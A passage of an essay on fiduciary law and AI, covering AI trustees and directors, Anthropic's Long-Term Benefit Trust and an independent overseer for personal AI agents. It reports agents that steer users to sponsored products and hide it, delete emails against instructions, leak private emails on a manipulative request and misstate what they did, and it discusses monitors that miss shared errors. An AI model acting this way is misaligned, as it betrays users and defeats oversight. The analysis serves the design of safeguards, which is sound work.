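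### When division makes fault easier to find

Clear assignments can also help a beneficiary. If only Martin can order a sale and must do so in writing, his signature shows who made the decision, and he also bears the main duty under the uniform act. Ferges and colleagues advise settlors to set out a clear procedure for giving directions and to require directors to accept the job in writing.

Software can keep better records than people. Jeff Mennen had no notes of the research he said he did, whereas a platform can log its settings, data and trades automatically. A log shows who raised a risk limit or ignored an alert, but it may not explain why the system chose an investment. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

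Speed also makes it harder for trustees to use an existing safeguard, asking a court for instructions before following a suspicious order. In the 2007 *Fischberg* case, which Ferges and colleagues describe, a protector told a Delaware trustee to send the trust's assets to an offshore account for the settlor's wife while she and the settlor were facing indictment for healthcare fraud. The trustee asked the court for instructions instead of paying, and the court found it not liable for failing to follow the order. Calder could ask a court about one suspicious payment, but could not do so for each of a thousand trades a night.

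In Erskine's scenario, the director is clearly at fault because he chose the platform and let it run unsupervised. The beneficiaries have no remedy because the trust's terms excused him in advance, so they need him to owe a duty. Priya's case needs a different solution, such as terms that make one fiduciary responsible for reviewing the whole trust every quarter, including any limits set in the software.

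### An AI trained on the settlor's records

Two American lawyers, Stephen Murphy and David Hirsch, proposed a different use of AI in May 2025. They would train a system on the settlor's emails, texts, social media posts, journals and answers to hypothetical questions to predict what she would have decided. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to help needy people in one California county. The trust's value rose sharply after her death, and a court had to consider whether she would have wanted to help people elsewhere.

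The most cautious option is for the AI system to advise a human trustee, who remains free to disagree. It could also share decisions with human co-trustees, or serve as protector or director. Murphy accepts that software probably cannot be a trustee under current law, because it is not a person or a legal entity. The same problem could arise for a director, because the Uniform Trust Code's old rule on directions, which Nenno quotes, covers powers given to a "person". The term means an individual, a company or another legal or commercial entity. Delaware's statute also refers to "persons".

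Murphy and Hirsch's workaround is to make a limited liability company the trustee, with a human manager whom the company's operating agreement requires to follow the AI. Murphy says the manager would protect the trust from the system's errors. But a manager who must obey cannot correct those errors, so the agreement would have to let him refuse bad instructions. That veto still would not let him step in when the system fails to act.

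The company would also owe the beneficiaries a trustee's duties, whatever its internal agreement required of the manager. If it paid Daniel $900,000 on the AI's reckless advice, Clara could sue it, but a company created only for Helen's trust might have no assets to pay her. Helen could require the company to carry insurance.

South Dakota makes it easier to use such a company as a director than as a trustee. The South Dakota Legislature exempts some companies from its trust-company rules if they exist only to act as protectors or advisers. One condition is that the trustee must be a South Dakota trust company or a bank with trust powers.

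Murphy warns that a settlor who keeps too much control through the AI could undo the trust's tax benefits and its protection from creditors. If Helen could change the system's answers by adding a diary entry, she would in effect be giving the trustee orders. She could prevent this by freezing the training records on the day she signs, but the system would then have no information about her later life. Her private messages might also become evidence in a family lawsuit.

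A more basic problem is that a prediction of Helen's wishes does not settle what a fiduciary should do. Her trustee owes loyalty to Daniel and Clara, and under *Grand View* a settlor's later wishes cannot change the purpose of a power. A system trained on thirty years of emails might mix the views Helen held when she created the trust with ones she formed later. It could also give a confident answer about Clara's accident even if Helen had never considered anything similar. The advisory version is therefore the most defensible, because Calder could treat the system's answer as evidence of Helen's wishes and still reject it.

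FFI Practitioner's *The Fifth Inheritance* asks at what point preserving a founder's wisdom becomes preserving control. Murphy and Hirsch, of the law firm McGuireWoods, share some of this doubt. The firm quotes them as saying that the question might not be whether such a system can be put in place, "but whether it should be".

### Whether an AI can be a fiduciary

Li (2024) argues in *Artificial Fiduciaries* that AI systems should be able to serve as independent directors on company boards. Term limits, outside audits and more disclosure have not made human directors truly independent, but she thinks AI directors could be. She would give them duties of care and loyalty, adapted to how algorithms work, and have them serve alongside people. In her view, the legal test should be whether an AI can achieve what the law expects of a fiduciary, not whether it resembles a human one. She acknowledges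 that an AI director might be biased or opaque, or might become a "super director" that dominates the board.

Reyes (2024), in *Trust Law and AI*, applies a similar idea to trusts, arguing that AI should be able to act as an acceptable trustee even where the trustee has discretion over who gets what. He suggests using human protectors to assist the AI and contract claims to deal with programming errors.

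The argument that an AI trustee would be independent has some merit. Calder might approve a $150,000 payment to Daniel because it fears dismissal, whereas an AI has no salary to lose. But the AI's supplier wants to keep its customers and may have its own investment funds to sell. An AI trustee would be independent only if the people who choose, configure and update it were independent too.

Brown, in *AI and trusteeship* (2025), rejects letting AI make trustees' discretionary decisions in English trusts. He argues that AI has no legal personality, that trustees can delegate only to legal persons, and that trusteeship depends on human conscience and judgment. AI may therefore keep records, calculate entitlements and analyze markets, but the trustee must make the discretionary decisions and answer for them.

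Brown's weakest argument is about judgment. He considers decisions like the one in a 1987 case beyond AI's current capabilities. In that case, a man entitled to 46/80 of a trust's shares in a Torquay hotel company asked the trustees to transfer them to him. The court refused because a controlling stake would have been worth more than 46/80 of the total value, and the shares went on the open market instead. But the extra value of control is a standard point in valuing companies, and current AI models can take it into account.

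His argument about legal personality is stronger, although a legislature could change the law. Calder is a company with no conscience of its own, yet the law lets it be a trustee. Beneficiaries can hold it to account because it has money, a license and officers whom a court can question. Rhee argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nobody, including an autonomous system, should run a business without duty and accountability. If a legislature made an AI a legal person but gave it no assets, Nora could win a judgment against it and still collect nothing. To prevent that, the legislature would have to require capital or insurance, probably from a company that stood behind the AI. That company might as well be the trustee and use the AI as a tool, which is close to the arrangement Brown already accepts.

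Helen could get some of the independence Li wants without a change in the law. Her terms could require Calder to submit every large payment to an AI system that neither Calder nor Ines had chosen, and to write down its reasons whenever it rejected the system's objection. Calder would still decide, and Clara could sue Calder if the decision breached its duty.

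## A trust that elects an AI company's directors: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A trust can also oversee a company that builds AI systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects most of its directors. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when the company's mission and profits conflict.

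The trust's designers included John Morley, the Yale law professor who was the reporter for the committee that drafted the Uniform Directed Trust Act. He and two law-firm partners, Berger and Simmerman, advised Anthropic as outside counsel. Their paper, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, is a first-hand account, but it comes from the company's own lawyers.

### A stockholder with a different aim

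Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), a law professor argues that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors had to accept it, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the platform. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern.

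As Anthropic explained in 2023, this legal form permits directors to consider the public but gives them little reason to. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The company therefore created a stockholder with no interest in profit and gave it votes in board elections. A 2021 investment agreement had provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which the trust replaced in 2023. At first the trust could elect one of five directors. By October 2026 it had four of seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

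Like the Wang Family Trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, with no beneficiaries in the ordinary sense. Its purpose matches the company's. Five voting trustees make its decisions. A separate administrative trustee, a Delaware institution, has a few narrow powers that keep the trust under Delaware's law and courts, much as a Sioux Falls company would for Helen.

### Who votes for which directors

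Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds details about who holds them.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
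| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not elect | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors | None |

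Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that the charter limits the trust's choice of director for one of its seats by requiring additional approval. That approval apparently comes from a board committee and the employees.

If the board still has seven seats, the trust can fill three by itself and the founders' share decides another three. The trust cannot choose the seventh director alone, and that director would have the deciding vote whenever the two groups split. Anyone who can withhold approval of the seventh director might also be able to keep the seat empty. According to loops, the charter from shortly before the offering lets the chief executive break a tied board vote. If that rule survived the offering, an empty seat would favor management.

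The founders' control could end before the trust's, because their share ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which slows a takeover.

### The trust's powers, compared with a protector's

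If Anthropic's board is like a trustee, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is like a protector. Its main power is to appoint and remove directors, as Ponder could appoint and remove trustees in *McLean*. It can replace directors who neglect the company's purpose, but it cannot tell them how to vote. The directors owe their duties to the company, just as Calder owes its duties to Daniel and Clara even though Ines can dismiss it.

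Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers described weaker rights in 2023. The company has to give the trust advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the shares. The trustees can then try to stop the action through the directors they elected.

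They do have a veto in one situation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, normally leaves the final decision on a risk assessment to the chief executive and a designated officer. But both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already create unavoidable risks, so Anthropic's would add relatively little. This is a sensible place for a veto, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. However, the policy is separate from the charter and is probably easier to change. The trustees, like Ines, also cannot refuse consent if nobody asks for it, and Sharma asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approval before it proceeds.

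The trustees have much better access to information than Ponder had. According to Morley and colleagues, they may request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. But as *Duemler* showed, people cannot request a document they have never heard of. The duty to give notice partly fixes this, but it applies only to certain actions and might not cover a worrying test result.

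### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so that the others regularly reconsider the appointment. Short terms make it easy to drop an idle trustee, but also let a majority drop a dissenter without proving fault.

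When Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, it said that the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. That rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, a financial stake like the one that contributed to a Guernsey protector losing his post. Friendships and shared opinions are still possible, and they may matter when trustees pick their successors.

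Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving at the time of the filing. Shah runs a global health organization. The other trustees were Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the fifth seat was empty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported Stubbs's appointment that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support him. The first group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, but none of the four later trustees made a career in AI safety research. However, electing directors requires judgment about people and institutions, and the trustees can ask the company for technical help. They could also easily answer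 the criticism by appointing an AI safety researcher to the empty seat.

### Who can sue them

Clara can sue Ines, at least if Helen's terms allow it, but humanity cannot sue Anthropic's trustees. Delaware law lets the terms of a purpose trust name people who may enforce it, and the terms of Anthropic's trust name the voting trustees, the company, the holder of the founders' share and certain large stockholders.

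The October filing revealed that an investor or group needs at least 10% of the voting power to sue, leaving out the trust's share and the founders' special share. They must have held it continuously for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected, a tenth of all the stock would be worth $150 billion, though the real threshold is somewhat lower because non-voting shares don't count. Even the seven co-founders, with about 240 million Class A shares each, together own only about a tenth of the company.

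A high threshold prevents nuisance suits, and Sharma points out that it does not limit stockholders' other legal remedies. But those who can enforce the trust are poorly placed to complain that the trustees are too lax. One is the company, which the trustees oversee. Large investors are more likely to sue over money lost to a cautious board than over a model released too soon. The best hope for such a complaint may be a dissenting trustee, if the trust's terms allow one trustee to sue alone.

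Even a willing plaintiff would struggle to prove a breach. The trustees must make sure that Anthropic "responsibly balances" profit against the public's interests, and almost any honest decision could fit that description. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. In *Grand View*, by contrast, the purpose was to benefit one family, so a court could see that removing the whole family defeated that purpose.

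### Changing the trust without the trustees' consent

The most serious early criticism came from AI Lab Watch, a blog that examines AI companies' safety practices. Morley and his colleagues had written that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers even if the trustees objected. Neither they nor Anthropic published the required percentages. The blog suspected that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could reach the threshold, and argued that the threat of such a change alone might keep the trustees from opposing stockholders.

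The designers called this power a failsafe. The arrangement was new and might not work, so they wanted a way to correct it, and they had the required majority increase as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to present it as an example for others. That is a reasonable case for having an override, and Helen might also want some way to replace a protector who had stopped doing the job. The complaint about secrecy still stood, because outsiders could not judge the failsafe without knowing how easily stockholders could use it.

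The 2026 filing shows that the shares of Amazon, Google and other strategic partners are mostly non-voting, so the fear that they would override the trust is now much weaker. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

The founders resemble settlors who want to keep a way to repair what they created. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also run the company as chief executive and president. In Helen's trust, the equivalent would be letting Calder's managers and staff take away Ines's powers whenever they agreed she had become a nuisance. But the founders need the employees' support, which is a real restriction if the staff care more about the mission than the share price. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor,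 so rivals cannot build up votes by hiring them.

OpenAI's experience suggests that employees may side with the chief executive. Its board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The LessWrong critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew on this to argue that real power in an AI company may not match the documents. If Anthropic's trustees caused the board to dismiss Dario Amodei, a staff threat to leave could defeat them before any formal vote. A formal override might at least make the dispute slower and more public than OpenAI's was.

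### What the filing settled

Critics had asked for three years to see the trust agreement, and loops repeated the request on October 7, 2026. Anthropic published the agreement less than three weeks later as an exhibit to the prospectus. That settled the complaint and replaced the vague description of who could enforce the trust with a definite rule. It does not excuse the delay, because investors and the public had to take the trust's strength on faith while it was gaining its board seats.

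The complaint about slow appointments is only partly out of date. AI Lab Watch noted that the trust was due to elect a director in the fall of 2023 and that Anthropic had not said whether it had. The trust later appointed Jay Kreps, the head of a software company. By 2026 it had the right to elect a majority, within the four years Anthropic had promised. But Kreps left in May 2026, and the trustees had still not filled his seat in early October. That left the trust with three directors on a board of six, short of a majority, and the chief executive could break ties.

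Two other directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and loops lists both as the trust's choices. The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

Nobody outside the company can yet tell how the trustees would act in a serious conflict. Their terms would let them replace directors who favored a profitable but dangerous release, and Sharma asks how a disagreement among management, the board and the trust would end. Outsiders could learn something about this if the trustees publicly explained their decisions to approve or reject risk reports. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the trust, so the trustees already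 have a place to publish such explanations.

### Overseeing directors is not overseeing an AI system

The comparison with a protector is limited because Anthropic's trustees oversee the people who govern the company, not what its AI systems do. The trustees elect directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in the company's day-to-day decisions.

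Suppose Daniel uses an assistant built on Claude to pay the boatyard's bills, and it sends $40,000 to a fake supplier. The trustees would probably never hear about it. If thousands of customers lost money the same way, the trustees could demand an explanation and eventually replace directors who had ignored the problem. To stop Daniel's payment, someone would have to check that particular assistant before the money left his account.

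## An independent overseer for a personal AI agent

The assistant that pays Daniel's bills is a personal AI agent, software that spends money, makes bookings and sends messages for one user. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an agent can take a goal, such as a week in Lisbon for under $2,000, then compare flights, fill in the forms and pay with a stored card. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that some agents pause for approval before each step, while others finish the whole job unsupervised.

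Daniel sets the goal, but the supplier shapes how the agent pursues it, through training and through standing instructions that he never sees. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that these instructions generally take priority over the user's. In its example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the $450 one because its supplier has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within his budget and never learns that he overpaid by $25. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

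There is some evidence that models behave this way. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. A brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues gives the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can also buy from competing websites. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. The brief shows that Amazon would gain if the agent favored it and that a shopper could not tell, but it does not show that the agent does so.

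Agents also fail in ways that benefit nobody or a stranger. A security researcher at Meta reported in February 2026 that her agent had deleted emails although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails containing bank details and medical records because an outsider had called the request urgent.

### Loyal agents and separate overseers

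None of the main proposals would give Daniel a separate overseer for his own agent. Most try to make the agent, or the company behind it, loyal.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in regulated fields such as health care and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users toward their own products against the users' interests, and use the data they collect only for the task unless the user consents to more. They would also need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) makes a similar case about chatbots that present themselves as advisers.

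Riedl and Desai want companies to train AI models to be loyal. In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), they add that agents should explain themselves in ways that let users prevent mistakes as well as correct them. These explanations would help Daniel if he read them.

Two other proposals would change who runs the agent. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* calls for a trusted organization to operate it. Whitt's *Rise of the Knowmebots* (2025) also favors trusted intermediaries with duties of care and loyalty, because an assistant without such duties may become a "double agent" that secretly works for someone else. A better operator would remove much of the conflict of interest, but Daniel would then depend on that operator as Helen's family depends on Calder.

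Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, comes closest to proposing a separate overseer. He calls using AI agents to monitor other agents promising but potentially dangerous, since the monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor and people may trust them too much. He also notes that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. A protector's powers could fill that gap, but Kolt does not propose an outside party that holds such powers for one user.

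Cheong and colleagues doubt that an agent can be loyal at all while its trainer, host, developer and user all steer it. They want better records and independent testing. Such tests could show that a product tends to favor sponsors, but would not stop a particular payment.

### Who can stop an agent now

Today, the power to stop an agent belongs mainly to its developer or its user. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. According to THE Journal, Microsoft's draft code of conduct from September 2026 would require its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

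These are sensible safeguards against a model that escapes its developer's control. They do little about the $450 purchase, because the company that could stop it profits from it. Daniel can switch off his agent, but he has no reason to until he notices something wrong.

Some companies already have agents check one another. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, FedEx arranges its agents in tiers of managers, auditors and workers. This arrangement can catch mistakes, but all the agents work for FedEx, so it gives customers no independent protection.

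### A protector for Daniel's agent

Suppose Daniel hires Larkin, an invented company, to oversee his agent. Larkin can suspend the agent, replace it with another from a list Daniel has approved, veto any payment above $300, and read the agent's records.

The bank has to be able to enforce the veto. Agents now present their users' credentials, so the bank cannot tell Daniel's agent from Daniel and cannot refuse a request that exceeds his instructions. Genasci Smith and colleagues recommend credentials that cover one task, expire quickly and can be canceled at any time. With such a credential, the bank could hold a $900 payment until Larkin approved it. A draft Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would have the US standards agency develop such credentials but would not yet require suppliers to use them.

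Replacing an agent is also harder than replacing a trustee, which can be done by letter, because the new agent is useful only if shops, banks and booking sites will deal with it. Whitt therefore wants the large AI companies to let outside personal agents connect to their systems.

**Scope of review.** If Larkin could block only payments that broke Daniel's instructions, it would have to approve the $450 purchase. It needs something like the wider role, so that it can also object to a suspicious payee or a plainly worse deal. But Daniel is an adult spending his own money, and he can answer his phone. Larkin should therefore hold any payment it objects to and ask Daniel, who should make the final decision. It should not refuse a purchase just because it disapproves. Erickson gives the example of a user who asks about vaping, where a good adviser would warn the user but not forbid it.

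A veto does not help if the agent never looks for cheaper insurance. Larkin can replace the agent for omissions like that.

**Independence.** The supplier must not choose, pay or be able to dismiss Larkin, and Larkin must take no commission from sellers. Daniel should pay the fee himself. That gives Larkin a reason to please him, but this is less dangerous than in Helen's trust because no other beneficiary's money is at stake. Larkin also needs technical independence, because if it uses a model similar to the agent's, it could miss the agent's mistakes even without any commercial ties.

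**Access to information.** Larkin cannot rely on the agent's account of what it did. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names that were still in its working memory. Larkin should get automatic logs of the agent's searches, the offers it found and the instructions it received, and compare them with the bank's records.

The supplier should also have to report, without being asked, any commercial rule that affects Daniel's purchases. Cheong and colleagues propose a similar record of each time a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals.

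This access creates a privacy risk, because someone who can read all of Daniel's records could work out that he is ill or in debt. For an ordinary payment, Larkin needs only the payee, the price, Daniel's instruction and the competing offers. Larkin should need Daniel's permission to open his messages.

**Liability.** Larkin should repay Daniel if it carelessly approves a bad payment, but the supplier should remain responsible for a disloyal agent even if Larkin approved the payment. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that lawsuits will rarely enforce a duty of loyalty, because each loss is usually small and hard to see. Larkin's contract should therefore promise refunds up to a fixed limit without requiring a lawsuit. If Larkin carelessly approved one bad $2,000 payment a year for every hundred customers, refunds would cost it $20 per customer per year.

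Banks already offer some protection. Riedl and Desai note that a bank can often reverse a payment if the agent exceeded its authority. The $450 purchase was within the agent's authority, so Daniel might not get his $25 back that way.

### How many errors an overseer would stop

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them wrong, and assume for now that Larkin checks them all. If Larkin catches 90% of the errors, it stops 18 and 2 go through. But if Larkin's model shares half of the agent's errors and cannot detect them, it catches 90% of the other 10, so it stops 9 and 11 go through.

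Larkin also blocks some good actions by mistake. If it blocks 5% of the 980 good actions, Daniel loses those 49 unless someone releases them.

| Overseer | Wrong actions that go through | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| One that catches 90% of all errors | 2 | 49 |
| One that cannot see half the errors | 11 | 49 |
| Two that cannot see the same half | About 10 | About 96 |

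The last row assumes that either overseer can block an action and that their other mistakes are independent. The second overseer stops less than one extra error but blocks 47 more good actions. Adding reviewers therefore helps little unless they make different mistakes.

With one overseer and shared errors, Larkin blocks 58 actions, of which only 9 are wrong, so it blocks more than five good actions for each error it stops. That may be worthwhile for a $40,000 invoice, but not for groceries.

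### What researchers have measured

The 90%, the 5% and the half are assumptions, but several studies suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance.

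That 60% covers only cases where both models are wrong, so an overseer could miss a smaller share of the agent's errors. Suppose Larkin's model works out each answer for itself and objects whenever it disagrees with the agent, so that it misses an error only by making the same one. If it is wrong in eight out of ten cases where the agent is wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the agent's, it misses 48% of the agent's errors. The assumption that it misses half is therefore plausible for two models with similar weaknesses, but would be too pessimistic if Larkin's model were usually right where the agent was wrong.

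In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from a rival that had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test.

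Choosing an overseer from a different supplier does not solve the problem of shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two to seven percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjustment for accuracy and other traits. Both studies also found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. These models make fewer mistakes in total, but an overseer may miss a larger share of them.

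Newer work also finds that different models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three models from different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that small models tend to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction. Mistakes in the answer key could produce that pattern, but removing the suspect questions changed the result only slightly. Unlike Kim and colleagues' study, it found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

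These studies used test questions and forecasts, not purchases, and many of the models are now old. They give Larkin a reason to test for shared errors, but are weaker evidence that it would miss exactly half. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures shared errors by running each model five times on every question. It then takes the pairs of runs in which at least one of two models is wrong and calculates how often both give the same wrong answer. Larkin could do the same with a few hundred past purchases, including some with planted errors, and choose the model whose errors overlap least with those of Daniel's agent.

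Simple checks may help more than a second language model. If a fake supplier sends Daniel a $40,000 invoice, a program can compare the bank account number with the one on last year's invoices, however convincing the new invoice looks. Larkin should also look up prices and payees from its own sources, because a web page that misleads the agent could mislead an overseer that reads the same page.

### Speed

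A person cannot check every action of a fast agent, and Kolt adds that relying too heavily on human supervision would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Larkin's payment limit avoids much of this problem. If 50 of the 1,000 actions Daniel's agent takes are payments above $300, the other 950 go ahead at once. Larkin's software can check the 50 in seconds and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. For concert tickets that may sell out, Daniel can approve a seller and a maximum price in advance.

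The limit leaves small payments unchecked, and a faulty agent can make many of them. At $250 a second, it could spend $8,750 in the 35 seconds that OpenAI allows for a halt. So Daniel also needs a daily spending cap at the bank, which works even if nobody is watching. The cap would also stop an agent from getting around Larkin's veto by splitting a large payment into small ones.

### Cost

Suppose an automatic check costs 5 cents, and a person's review of a blocked action costs $4. Checking all 1,000 actions costs $50, and reviewing the 58 that Larkin blocks costs $232. The total is $282, or about $31 for each of the 9 errors Larkin stops.

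If Larkin checks only the 50 large payments, the bill falls to about $14. Stopping an error still costs $31 on average if large payments go wrong as often as small ones, but each error in a large payment is likely to be more expensive. The review also means that most of the 49 wrongly blocked actions are delayed rather than lost.

At these prices, a check before payment would cost more than the $25 it saved on the $450 purchase. It would cost less to look for that kind of steering afterwards. Larkin could compare a sample of each month's purchases with the other offers in the logs, and replace the agent if it kept choosing the supplier's partners. Larkin can therefore use the veto mainly to prevent large, sudden losses and the records to find small, repeated ones.

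### An overseer that nobody can sue or shame

The threat of a penalty helps keep a human fiduciary honest. Kolt points out that software does not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so fines, prison and disgrace may not deter it. Programming it to care about its own money could create a new conflict of interest, and programming it to value its freedom could give it a reason to resist shutdown. An AI overseer would have the same problem.

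As with an AI trustee, a company should hold the office and use the software as a tool. Larkin can lose customers, money and its reputation, and it should have to carry insurance against large claims.

Some of the objection still holds, because a company can blame an error on software that nobody fully understands. Daniel's contract should therefore make the refund depend on facts he can show. For example, Larkin would owe him the refund if it approved a payment to an account different from the one on the supplier's earlier invoices.

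### Users who click through

Asking for the user's consent is a safeguard only if the user reads the request. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) note that most people do not read the contracts they accept online. They add that an AI system trained to increase clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in a way that gets uninformed consent, even if nobody intended this.

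This is a good reason to have an overseer, because Larkin can read what Daniel skips. But Daniel still has to decide about the payments Larkin holds. If Larkin sent him all 58 blocked actions, about five in six alerts would be false alarms, and he would soon approve them without looking. With the $300 limit and the same error rates, Larkin would block about three payments per 1,000 actions, and its staff could clear most false alarms before they reached him.

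Daniel might also click through the choice of overseer. A supplier could offer a friendly company as the default during setup, and most users would accept it. Banning suppliers from owning overseers would not be enough, because an overseer that gets most of its customers from one supplier will be reluctant to offend that supplier. The bank could instead ask Daniel to choose from several overseers, with none preselected, when he first lets an agent use his account.

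The alert should state the problem in one sentence, such as "This account number is different from the one you paid last year." If Daniel does not reply, the $40,000 should stay in his account.
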